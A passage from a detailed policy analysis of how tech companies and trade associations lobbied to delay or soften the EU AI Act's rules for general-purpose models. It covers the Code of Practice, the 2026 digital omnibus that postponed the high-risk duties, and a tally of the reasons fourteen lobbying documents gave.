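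The civil society signatories feared that once legislators reopened the law to change its dates, they would change other parts of it too. They wrote that the EU's first simplification package, on sustainability, had "significantly diluted" the laws it covered and led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The executives had given them good reason for this fear by asking for a pause partly to simplify the rules. The signatories wanted the Commission to base any amendment on evidence, with a full impact assessment and a public consultation.

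They also blamed industry for the late standards, calling companies "mainly responsible for delaying this process". If this was right, companies were citing a delay they had caused as a reason for more delay. But the signatories gave little evidence of who had slowed the work, and "industry" covers many companies that had no part in writing standards. Standerski had warned more modestly in June that a postponement could give industry players a reason to put off work on the standards, a risk that exists whoever caused the original delay.

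The argument about standards could not settle the dispute over GPAI models, because the document missing for those models was the Code. Companies were not writing the Code, so they were not directly responsible for it being late, though their many objections may have slowed the drafting.

### The Code comes out

The Code appeared on 10 July, a week after the executives' letter, but trade associations still wanted more time. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that CCIA's Boniface de Champris complained that companies were "left in the dark" so close to the deadline, and that the Information Technology Industry Council wanted the Commission's guidelines to give them longer to comply. The Commission had promised that companies that signed the Code would be better off than those that did not, but Stieffatre reported in *Following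 publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* that de Champris thought they would be worse off.

Five MEPs objected that in the final weeks the Commission had allowed cuts to the rules on public transparency and weaker provisions on risk, without consulting Parliament. They added that most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft". Sifted had also reported that EU officials presented a final draft to model providers on 2 July. These accounts lend some support to the earlier allegation by Nemitz and Oueslati that leading US companies saw the text before others did, although that allegation concerned meetings before 30 June.

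The European Commission set no deadline for signing the Code, but it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August so that it would know who intended to follow the Code when the duties began. On that day it announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but it is unclear why the list shrank.

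| Company | Signed the letter of 3 July | Signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Black Forest Labs | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | No | No |

Mistral asked for a two-year pause on 3 July and had signed the Code by 1 August. These actions are consistent, because a company can want a law delayed and still choose the easiest way to comply once it fails to get the delay. But Mistral had less than a month to study the final text before signing, which suggests that the Code's late arrival was not a serious obstacle for it.

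### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also expected the Code to throttle the development of AI models in Europe. Trade associations had been arguing for months that the Code went beyond the Act's scope.

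Kaplan cited the executives' letter in support. He described its signatories as 44 of Europe's largest businesses, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. Bosch, Siemens and SAP are not on the published list, although the heads of Siemens and SAP did criticise the EU's AI rules in a newspaper interview. The letter was also weak support for rejecting the Code, because it was written before the final text came out and complained that the Code was not yet available.

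By refusing, Meta gave up the Code's benefits but kept its duties under the Act.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025) reported on 31 July that the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. The chapter it signed contains the commitments on systemic risk and outside evaluation. xAI would have had the most reason to reject that chapter if it had thought the science too immature for such commitments.

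### The first year without fines

The GPAI duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine providers for breaking them. For that year, the Commission also offered some leniency to companies that signed the Code.

The European Commission described this leniency in two slightly different ways. In its answers on the final Code, it presumed that signatories with unfinished commitments were acting in good faith and said the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its separate answers about signing, it was more guarded, saying only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It gave cybersecurity as an example of something that might take time. In both versions, the AI Office would work with the company towards full compliance.

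Suppose the company in the earlier example had signed the Code and finished its risk assessment before releasing the model in September 2025, but needed until March 2026 to complete the required protections against theft of the model's weights. The Act required adequate protection from September. The AI Office would probably have accepted the six-month gap if the company was open about it and kept working. It would have had less reason to be lenient with a company that ignored its commitments for a year, because the Office's promise of leniency depended on good faith.

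For this company, the leniency delayed one measure, which was much narrower than the pause the executives wanted. The company still had to tell the Commission about its model, assess the risks, and finish the remaining work by August 2026. Under a two-year pause, it would have had no GPAI duties until August 2027.

The leniency came closer to meeting a different request. Google and other companies had asked for a grace period to comply with the Code, Kroet reported, and the Commission had publicly considered the end of 2025 as a cut-off. Its eventual promise had no such cut-off and could cover unfinished measures until August 2026. Regnier was right about the law when he said "no grace period", but signatories got something similar in practice. Non-signatories also faced no fines during the first year, but the promise gave companies another reason to sign, because only signatories had any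 assurance that the AI Office would excuse unfinished work.

The promise was also less secure than a legal pause, which would have bound the Commission. It stated how the Commission intended to act, and its wording varied between web pages.

During that year, according to the European Commission, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expected these dialogues to intensify after it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and would use its formal powers when the dialogues proved insufficient. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights wanted a firmer approach, and both have called for strong enforcement of the AI rules,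 as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

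## The digital omnibus: what was delayed and what was not

In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the GPAI duties but left open whether to delay the high-risk duties. Four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and by July 2026 Parliament and the Council had passed a law that did so. During the negotiations Meta again asked for a pause that would include GPAI models, but legislators changed none of the GPAI dates.

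### From the consultation to the final law

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) reports 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 on the use of AI, cybersecurity and data. A call for evidence on simplifying digital law, open from 16 September to 14 October, drew 513 responses, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey. Officials also held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders that year.

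The proposal came out on 19 November, five weeks after the call for evidence closed. The civil society groups that opposed a delay had asked in July for a full impact assessment, but the Commission did not do one. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept for the dates, because the Commission could have compared a one-year delay with a two-year one, or a delay for high-risk systems alone with the pause of the whole Act that Meta wanted. Instead it published a staff working document on costs and savings, and estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million.

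The Council, where national governments negotiate, settled its position in March 2026, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about Annex I, the list of EU product laws that helps determine which AI-equipped products count as high-risk. They reached a political agreement on 7 May. Six days later, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council promised in writing to accept the agreed text.

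Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. If it had not taken effect by then, companies would have had to comply with duties that both institutions had already agreed to postpone.

### Which dates moved

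The final dates in the table come from Articles 111 and 113 of the AI Act, as amended by the omnibus.

| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
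| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| GPAI duties for new models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
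| GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The marking duty requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect that it is artificial. The duty applies to AI systems, so it is separate from the GPAI duties, but it affects many of the same companies. A company that offers both a language model and a chatbot built on it got four extra months to mark the existing chatbot's output, but no extra time to assess the model's risks.

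The delay for high-risk systems can last much longer than the table suggests, because the Act largely exempts systems that are on the market before the duties begin. They have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. For example, if a company starts selling a CV-sorting tool to private employers in November 2027, the original timetable would have required the tool to comply from its first day on sale. Under the omnibus, the tool goes on sale a month before the duties start, so the company can keep selling it without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Legislators also clarified that one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. If the tool were intended for public authorities, it would have to comply by August 2030 even if its design did not change.

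The GPAI rules have no such permanent exemption, only the two extra years for older models.

### Why legislators replaced the trigger with fixed dates

The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when it decided that companies had adequate support, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or guidelines. The duties would have begun six months after that decision for listed uses and twelve months after it for regulated products. If the decision came late or never came, the duties would have started on the latest possible dates.

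This trigger was close to the Polish idea of June 2025, under which a law would not apply until its compliance tools were ready. The drawback was that a company could not know its deadline until the Commission acted. The German AI Association (2026), which broadly welcomed the omnibus, complained on 13 March that the trigger created "new uncertainty" and that companies could not plan.

Legislators dropped the trigger and made the Commission's latest possible dates the only dates. Companies got the certainty they wanted and the longest delay the Commission had proposed, which applies even if the standards are ready early. They lost no protection against a very late Commission decision, because the proposal would have started the duties on those same dates anyway. In either version, a company could face the duties without finished standards. In a recital, legislators told the Commission to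 have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays".

### The official reason for the delay

The Commission justified the delay by citing gaps in preparation that it feared would raise costs and slow innovation. Its consultations had shown that member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules and the bodies that would check products. Harmonised standards, guidance and other compliance tools were also missing.

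Legislators gave much the same reasons in recital 40 of the final law. They said that delays to standards, specifications, guidance and national authorities made the high-risk duties harder to apply and risked "a significant increase in implementation costs", so the original date was no longer justified.

In recital 37, legislators listed bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack as specific risks that the high-risk requirements address. They treated these as known problems for which companies still lacked detailed technical instructions. Neither they nor the Commission argued that the risks of AI were too poorly understood to regulate. Standards may have been late partly because these problems are hard to measure, but that was not part of the official case for delay.

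The official reasons also apply poorly to GPAI models. Their providers already had the Code and the Commission's guidelines, and did not depend on national authorities. In its proposal, the Commission described the GPAI duties as "already applicable" and listed the Code among the tools that made the rules clearer. A company could still object that the Code was unclear or too demanding, but no longer that it was missing, as the executives had complained in July 2025.

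### Meta's request to pause the GPAI rules

On 26 March 2026, the day Parliament adopted its amendments, Meta's German subsidiary asked Germany's digital ministry to support a pause of "the full AI framework", including the rules for GPAI models. The two-page paper making the request, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, has no named author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) lists it as the subsidiary's filing (SG2603310073). The subsidiary sent the ministry two other papers on digital law the same day.

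Meta wanted one starting date for all the remaining grace periods, in August 2028 at the earliest. It argued that the pause would leave time for a "competitiveness-driven review" of the law, which it thought the EU should have done before proposing the Act. It also expected a coordinated delay to give companies legal certainty and time to prepare, but did not mention the state of risk science.

Meta's request went further in one respect than the executives' letter of July 2025, which sought to stop duties that had not yet begun. The GPAI duties had applied for almost eight months when Meta sent its paper. The company in the earlier example, which released a model with systemic risk in September 2025, had duties from the day of release. If legislators had put Meta's pause into the omnibus, those duties would have stopped applying in July 2026, days before the Commission could fine anyone for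 breaching them, and resumed two years later at the earliest.

The argument about preparation is weak for a company that should already have been complying. Meta had more to gain from a pause than most of its competitors, because it had refused to sign the Code and had to prove its compliance without it. The argument about competitiveness is more serious, since the cost of the GPAI rules is a fair subject for review. But the EU could have reviewed the rules while they applied, as it does with many other laws.

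Neither the Commission's proposal nor the final law contains a pause for GPAI models. Meta's paper suggests that Parliament and the Council had not proposed one either. Meta asked for the pause to cover everything "rather than limiting the delay to the high-risk regime alone", which implies that the texts under negotiation had that limit. Meta cited wording from Parliament to support its two other requests, but it cited no institution to support the pause.

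The table shows what became of all three requests.

| Meta's request in March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Keep Parliament's clause telling national authorities to consider competitiveness and innovation when enforcing the Act, and extend it to the AI Office | No such clause |
| Pause all the rules, including those for GPAI models, until at least August 2028 | Only the high-risk duties for regulated products start that late |
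| Use Parliament's wording for a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent | The ban spares general systems with adequate safeguards, as Meta wanted, but legislators rewrote the wording and extended the ban to child sexual abuse material |

Meta preferred Parliament's version of the ban because it exempted providers with effective safety measures and did not stop companies from developing the underlying capabilities. Both ideas survived in the final law, but this may not be due to Meta, because Parliament had already written them into its text before Meta asked the German government to support them. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

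### What did change for GPAI providers

The omnibus did not amend Articles 53 to 55, which contain the providers' duties. It ended the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The other main changes for these companies concern the products they build on their own models.

The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, if a company builds a language model and offers a chatbot based on it, the AI Office supervises both, but national authorities still supervise a credit-scoring tool that a bank builds on the same model. Exceptions to the AI Office's role include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts.

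For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises, and make its promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists an investigation or ignores a decision. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €14 million a day. Companies may still prefer this to dealing with 27 national authorities, a prospect that was one of the fears behind the founders' letter in 2025.

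The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for these new tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Legislators added a requirement that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but left the amount to the normal EU budget process. If the AI Office gets too few new staff to supervise the many additional systems, it could have less time for GPAI models, even though the rules for those models did not change.

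The omnibus also lets GPAI providers, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, and the omnibus extends it to other AI systems and to models. A developer can now use such data to check whether its language model treats job applicants differently by ethnicity, if other data would not be enough. Legislators stated that the provision does not require such checks.

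### Did the Commission follow the lobbyists?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026) compares the Commission's proposed amendments to EU data protection law and the AI Act with passages from lobbying papers and consultation responses. The two groups concluded that a year-long campaign by large technology companies and the Trump administration to delay the AI Act had "clearly paid off".

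The table takes their main examples on the AI Act and adds what happened in the final law.

| Demand | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act | Delay for high-risk duties and a grace period for marking | Same scope, with a shorter grace period for marking |
| CCIA: delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards are available | As above | As above |
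| DigitalEurope: delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after the standards come out | Delay linked to standards or other support, with a final date | Fixed dates |
| DOT Europe: no registration for systems in high-risk areas that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Registration abolished for these systems | Registration kept but simplified |
| Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: allow sensitive data for bias checks on all AI systems and GPAI models | Allowed | Allowed where strictly necessary |

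The proposal gave industry much of what it wanted on high-risk systems. On timing, it most closely matched DigitalEurope's demand, since both linked the start of the duties to standards. It matched Google's demand on sensitive data even more closely, because Google specifically named GPAI models and the Commission included models in its amendment.

But the texts may match because both responded to the same problem. The standards were late, and anyone who noticed this might have proposed waiting for them. The Polish government and Virkkunen had both raised a delay in June 2025, months before the autumn consultation in which CCIA, DigitalEurope and Meta made the demands that the two groups quote. Lobbyists may still have influenced the idea, because Poland had consulted industry associations before raising it. But a match between a consultation response and the proposal cannot show where the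 idea came from.

The choice of examples is also a problem, because a comparison that starts from the Commission's amendments will find demands that it met and miss many that it rejected. The analysis includes Meta's demand for a pause in the successful campaign for delay, but Meta wanted the whole Act paused and got a delay for only part of it. CCIA also asked for more than the Commission proposed. Estimating influence would require listing everything the companies asked for, counting how much of it the Commission accepted, and doing the same for groups with opposing views. Even then, the Commission might have agreed with some demands on their merits.

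An internal draft that changed after a meeting with a company would be better evidence, as would unusual wording that appeared first in a lobbying paper and then in the proposal. For the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl show similar aims but no such evidence. They do show that the companies had the means to press their case. They put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023, and counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of Parliament since the 2024 election. Meta met four such members in the week of 8 December 2025, and most of the meeting records mention the omnibus.

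The two groups also overstated the effect of the delay when they wrote that companies could release risky systems "without any safeguards". The Act's bans on certain practices, its GPAI duties and data protection law applied throughout. The groups' account of registration became outdated when legislators kept the requirement. The Commission had wanted to let a provider that judged its recruitment tool not to be high-risk do so without telling the public. Under the final law, the provider must still enter the tool in the EU database, though with less information.

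### Critics who thought the law changed too little

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, thinks the Act overregulates AI, especially high-risk systems. In September, she argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that the omnibus did not fix this. She called its changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only given itself more time.

"Cosmetic" is too strong a word for the omnibus, because it changed the content of the high-risk rules as well as their dates. Most of the requirements will still apply in December 2027 much as legislators wrote them in 2024, and if they are badly designed, a delay will not improve them. But legislators took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component,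 so that a machine is not high-risk just because AI makes it more efficient or convenient. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where other product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. These changes could matter more to an engineering company than the new dates. Civil society groups had warned that legislators who reopened the Act to change its dates would change its content too. They were right, although some of the changes, such as the ban on non-consensual sexual images, made the law stricter.

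German industry had also asked for more than a postponement. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a position paper by BDI, the country's main industry federation, called for longer high-risk timelines, simpler conformity assessments and a better fit with existing product laws. The German AI Association also saw a need for further legislation, and cited savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as evidence of how heavy the burden was. That is more than eleven times the Commission's highest estimate for the AI omnibus, so the figure probably covers the EU's wider simplification of digital law.

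### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over GPAI providers on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. For now, it can use them only for models released since August 2025, but these probably include most of the strongest models on the market.

The first months of enforcement may produce few public records. The AI Office planned to try technical dialogues before using its formal powers, so a company could change its risk assessment under pressure without the public knowing. The omnibus adds a publication requirement for AI systems, but it applies only late in the process, when the AI Office finds that a system breaks the rules or makes a company's commitments binding. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings.

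Companies may push to delay the high-risk dates again. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, fourteen months before the duties for listed uses begin. If other standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can repeat an argument that legislators have already accepted. The Commission is also conducting a "fitness check" of EU digital law as a whole, which gives companies another chance to ask for changes.

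Meta continued to lobby after the political agreement of 7 May. In the last week of May it sent a further paper on simplifying digital law to Germany's digital ministry, the Chancellery and members of the Bundestag. Meta updated its entry in the German Lobbyregister on 31 August 2026, five weeks after the omnibus took effect, and still listed a pause in implementing the AI Act and an extension of the enforcement process among its aims. This is only modest evidence of an active campaign, because companies do not always remove old aims from such entries.

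## Which reasons the appeals gave, document by document

In April 2025 Microsoft told the German government that evaluation science was too young to justify mandatory outside testing. Three months later, the executives who asked for a two-year pause did not mention the science at all. A rough count shows which of them was more typical. It covers fourteen documents from late 2024 to March 2026, including company papers, statements by trade associations and the executives' letter, and sorts their reasons into five classes:

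- scope: the Code would demand more than the Act does;
- burden: complying would cost too much, expose trade secrets or restrict the use of copyrighted training data;
- competitiveness: the rules would hold back AI, investment or growth in Europe;
- documents: the Code, guidelines or harmonised standards that companies need are not ready;
- science: researchers know too little about the risks or about how to test for them.

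A general remark about innovation does not count as competitiveness unless the author connects it to Europe's economy or to AI development there.

### Missing documents and missing methods

The last two classes are easy to confuse, partly because companies use the word "standards" for both. A reason belongs under documents if the objection would disappear once the EU published the missing document. It belongs under science if the company would still object because nobody knows how to make the measurement.

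In the letter organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, executives complained that the duties for general-purpose AI models were about to start without a Code of Practice. The Commission resolved that complaint by publishing the Code a week later, but model tests had not become any more reliable.

In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft, by contrast, objected to what the draft Code required, so publishing the draft unchanged would have made matters worse for the company. Only better ways of validating outside tests could have met its objection. Even here, only three of Microsoft's twelve recommendations clearly rest on the weakness of scientific methods (those on outside testing, manipulation and tests in languages other than English). In five, Microsoft says that the draft went beyond the Act or departed from it.

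An appeal can fall into both classes, as Microsoft's did when the company called "evaluation science and standards" nascent. The causes may also be linked, since standards bodies could be late because the methods are unsettled, but the test only separates the arguments that companies made.

### The fourteen documents

Meta wrote three of the appeals. Facebook Germany's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025) is the earliest, a two-page paper listed in the German lobby register as number SG2506240067. Meta's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, to members of the Bundestag on 23 May and to the economy ministry on 13 June. In the register entry, the subsidiary asks for a pause in implementing the Act, a longer enforcement process and better coherence with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act,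 so that AI innovation in Europe can continue. It sent the first copy two weeks before Poland raised the idea of a pause with EU ministers, so at least one large GPAI provider was apparently asking for a delay before most of the public calls.

Meta (2025) made a much longer case on 14 October, the last day of the Commission's call for evidence on simplifying digital law. In the third paper, from March 2026, Meta asked for all the rules to be paused.

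The trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked for a delay to only the high-risk duties in its *Digital simplification package* (2025), dated 4 June. CCIA Europe (2025), another trade association, wanted to pause implementation of the Act generally, including the GPAI rules due that August, as MLex's *Tech industry group calls for pausing the EU AI Act's rules* (2025) confirms.

| Date | Document | Request | Reasons |
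|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Hugging Face's comments on the first draft | Change the Code | Science |
| 28 November 2024 | ACT's reply to the European Commission survey | Change the Code | Burden |
| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* | Change the Code | Scope, burden, partly science |
| 17 February 2025 | Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* | Change the Code | Scope, burden, competitiveness |
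| 28 March 2025 | eco's position on the third draft | Change the Code | Scope |
| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* | Change the Code | Scope, burden, documents, science |
| May 2025 | Statement by EuroISPA and nine other associations | Change the Code | Scope, burden, competitiveness |
| 19 May 2025 | Meta's paper in the Facebook Germany entry | Postpone the Act | Burden, competitiveness |
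| 4 June 2025 | DIGITALEUROPE's recommendations | Postpone the high-risk duties and amend the Act | Burden, competitiveness, documents |
| 6 June 2025 | Helzer and Torres for the US Chamber of Commerce | Postpone the Act | Burden, competitiveness, documents |
| 26 June 2025 | CCIA Europe's statement | Postpone the Act | Competitiveness, documents |
| 3 July 2025 | EU AI Champions Initiative letter | Postpone the main duties and simplify them | Competitiveness, documents |
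| 14 October 2025 | Meta's submission | Postpone the Act and delete its GPAI chapter | All five |
| 26 March 2026 | Meta's *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity* | Postpone the Act | Competitiveness |

Microsoft only partly made the scientific argument for delay in its February paper. It implied that risk assessment methods were still changing but did not call the tests unreliable.

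Seven of the documents call for changes to the Code and seven for a delay to the law. None calls for both, although the ten associations came close by asking that companies have "sufficient time to comply".

| Reason | Requests to change the Code | Requests for delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Burden | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Competitiveness | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Documents | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Science | 2, and 1 in part | 1 | 3, and 1 in part |

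Science was the least common reason. It appeared more often in requests to change the Code than in requests for delay, but the difference is too small to mean much by itself. The stronger result is that all seven requests for delay cited competitiveness and only one cited science. Microsoft's June 2025 request for extra time to carry out the Code fits this pattern, because it was based on the Code's late arrival.

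### What the count leaves out

Companies or associations published the fourteen documents, or German law made them public, so they are not a random sample. Google, Microsoft and Meta wrote six of them, and Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote none. The count gives a single sentence the same weight as ten pages of argument. The rows for Hugging Face, eco, the US Chamber, CCIA and Meta's May paper record only the main arguments, so a reason missing from those rows is weaker evidence that the document didn't give it than a reason missing from the row for a full policy paper. Meta's register entry summarizes the May paper together with two papers from 2026, so some of the reasons in it may not date from May.

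Private conversations are missing. The Irish Times (2026) asked the Commission for letters that executives of Meta, Amazon and Google had sent to Virkkunen, and got them a year later, only after an appeal. Associations also spoke directly to national officials. The Council of the European Union's *Presentation by DigitalEurope* (2025) records one such occasion, a meeting of the Council's working party on competitiveness on 10 July, the day the Code came out.

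The count probably understates how often companies used the science argument against parts of the Code. Their best opportunities to raise technical objections were the provider workshops and their survey replies, which the AI Office kept confidential. The chairs' notes on the second draft show that providers had called the supply of outside assessors "nascent", so Microsoft was probably not the only company to raise this objection. Undisclosed science arguments for delay are less likely, because anyone who wanted a new law had to persuade politicians and mostly did so in public. But Meta sent its May paper to ministries and members of parliament without publicizing it, and other companies may have made similar requests in countries where no register would have disclosed them.

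### Why copyright mattered so much

BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the Code's "make or break" chapter and explained to a Swedish ministry that it "touches upon the heart of the data collection practices". Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, much of it under copyright. EU law generally lets them mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out. The Act requires GPAI providers to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and the Code had to explain what the policy should contain. This affected every provider that signed the Code, including those whose models were far below the systemic-risk threshold.

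The companies also had to consider lawsuits. Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted a list of every copyrighted title used in training, because without one authors could not file complaints or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. A developer that published such a list might provide evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

In the second draft, the chairs wanted providers to check datasets they obtained from others for copyright problems. A developer that bought a collection of a million e-books, for example, would have had to look into where the books came from before training on them. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof", and Microsoft asked the chairs to delete two of them. Normally, a rightsholder who sues has to prove infringement, but the companies thought the draft would make them prove in advance that they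 had not infringed.

This was an exaggeration, since a voluntary code cannot change who has to prove what in court. The code could still have created a lot of work, because large datasets have many sources and their compilers often keep poor records. But authors have a harder problem, since they usually cannot see the training data. Nicole Pfister Fetz, also of the European Writers' Council, complained that companies had used authors' works without asking "and now we have to prove they used it".

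Google asked in February for opt-outs and dataset checks to be subject to "reasonable efforts". In the third draft, three weeks later, the chairs asked signatories to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about data from third parties. They also replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory counts these changes as concessions to the industry. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its copyright section as a simpler and clearer version that keeps the core of the earlier drafts. The shared wording suggests that Google influenced the draft, but the second draft had already used a similar phrase about lawful access to content. Google may simply have asked the chairs to use their own phrase more widely.

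Google and Meta also objected to applying EU copyright rules to training outside the EU. Under recital 106 of the Act, a company that offers a model in Europe should have a copyright policy that meets EU standards, even if it trained the model legally in the United States. Meta made the serious legal argument that copyright is territorial and that a recital should not override this principle. Legislators included the recital to keep developers from gaining an advantage over European competitors by training wherever the rules were weakest.

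Copyright may have been the companies' greatest concern, though their objections to the copyright rules don't depend on whether anyone can test a model for dangerous capabilities. An employee of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This comes from one anonymous source, but BusinessEurope's paper suggests the same, and Google listed copyright before outside testing in its complaints.

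### The complaint that the Code went beyond the Act

eco, the German internet industry association, gave the complaint about scope its most principled form. It wrote that the Act was already a "democratically agreed balance" of interests, so anyone who wanted to add to it should go through the legislature. The point has force, because the people who wrote the Code were appointed experts. But legislators had deliberately left the details to them, and a code that only repeated the Act would have helped no one. Whether the chairs went too far has to be decided clause by clause.

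Microsoft cited some clauses that readers can check. Under the third draft, providers would document how much computing power a model needs when people use it. Microsoft replied that the Act covers only the computing power used to develop the model. Providers would also report near-misses under the draft, whereas the Act mentions only serious incidents. The chairs could meet these precise objections by deleting a few lines.

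Google was less careful. In *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page German paper for members of the Bundestag, it complained of mandatory outside assessments "at every development step" (in translation), which the second draft did not require. Google correctly described the leaders of the working groups as academics and experts in this paper, but called them "members of civil society" in the one it sent to the finance ministry the same day.

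Complaints about scope appear in five of the seven requests to change the Code but in only one request for delay, probably because delay would not resolve them. If the Code demands more than the Act, the remedy is to shorten the Code, since postponing the Act would leave the extra demands in place. The complaints may also have had some success by July. Bitkom found the final Code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the law, although it still wanted less bureaucracy.

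### Trade secrets and costs

Every GPAI provider has to document its models, and companies feared that the details would help competitors. Google did not want to report exact parameter counts or the energy use of its training infrastructure, and suggested broad bands instead. Microsoft suggested ranges for the amount of training data. It also proposed that providers describe how their design choices affect a model's behaviour, instead of how the design differs from the standard one. A regulator might find that more useful, because it oversees how models behave.

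The fear of exposure is more convincing for public reports than for documents that go only to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. DIGITALEUROPE argued that authorities lacked the technical means to protect source code from theft, and wanted to remove their right to see it. Theft would do damage, but inspectors could examine the code on the company's premises without taking a copy. Without access, they would have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

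Meta wrote in October that the GPAI duties would cost millions of euros for each model release and require tens of full-time technical staff. It gave no breakdown, and it is hard to tell how much of this a developer would spend on testing and documentation anyway. ACT made a more modest case for small firms, asking for lighter duties and ready-made forms. Costs that a large developer would barely notice could matter a great deal to a company with ten employees, so ACT's case was a better argument for adjusting the duties to a company's size than for relaxing them for everyone.

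The Star's *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025), published on the day of the executives' letter, listed cost and uncertainty about how to comply among companies' reasons for wanting a pause. It did not mention trade secrets or copyright, perhaps because these mattered less to the many signatories that had no models of their own.

### Competitiveness

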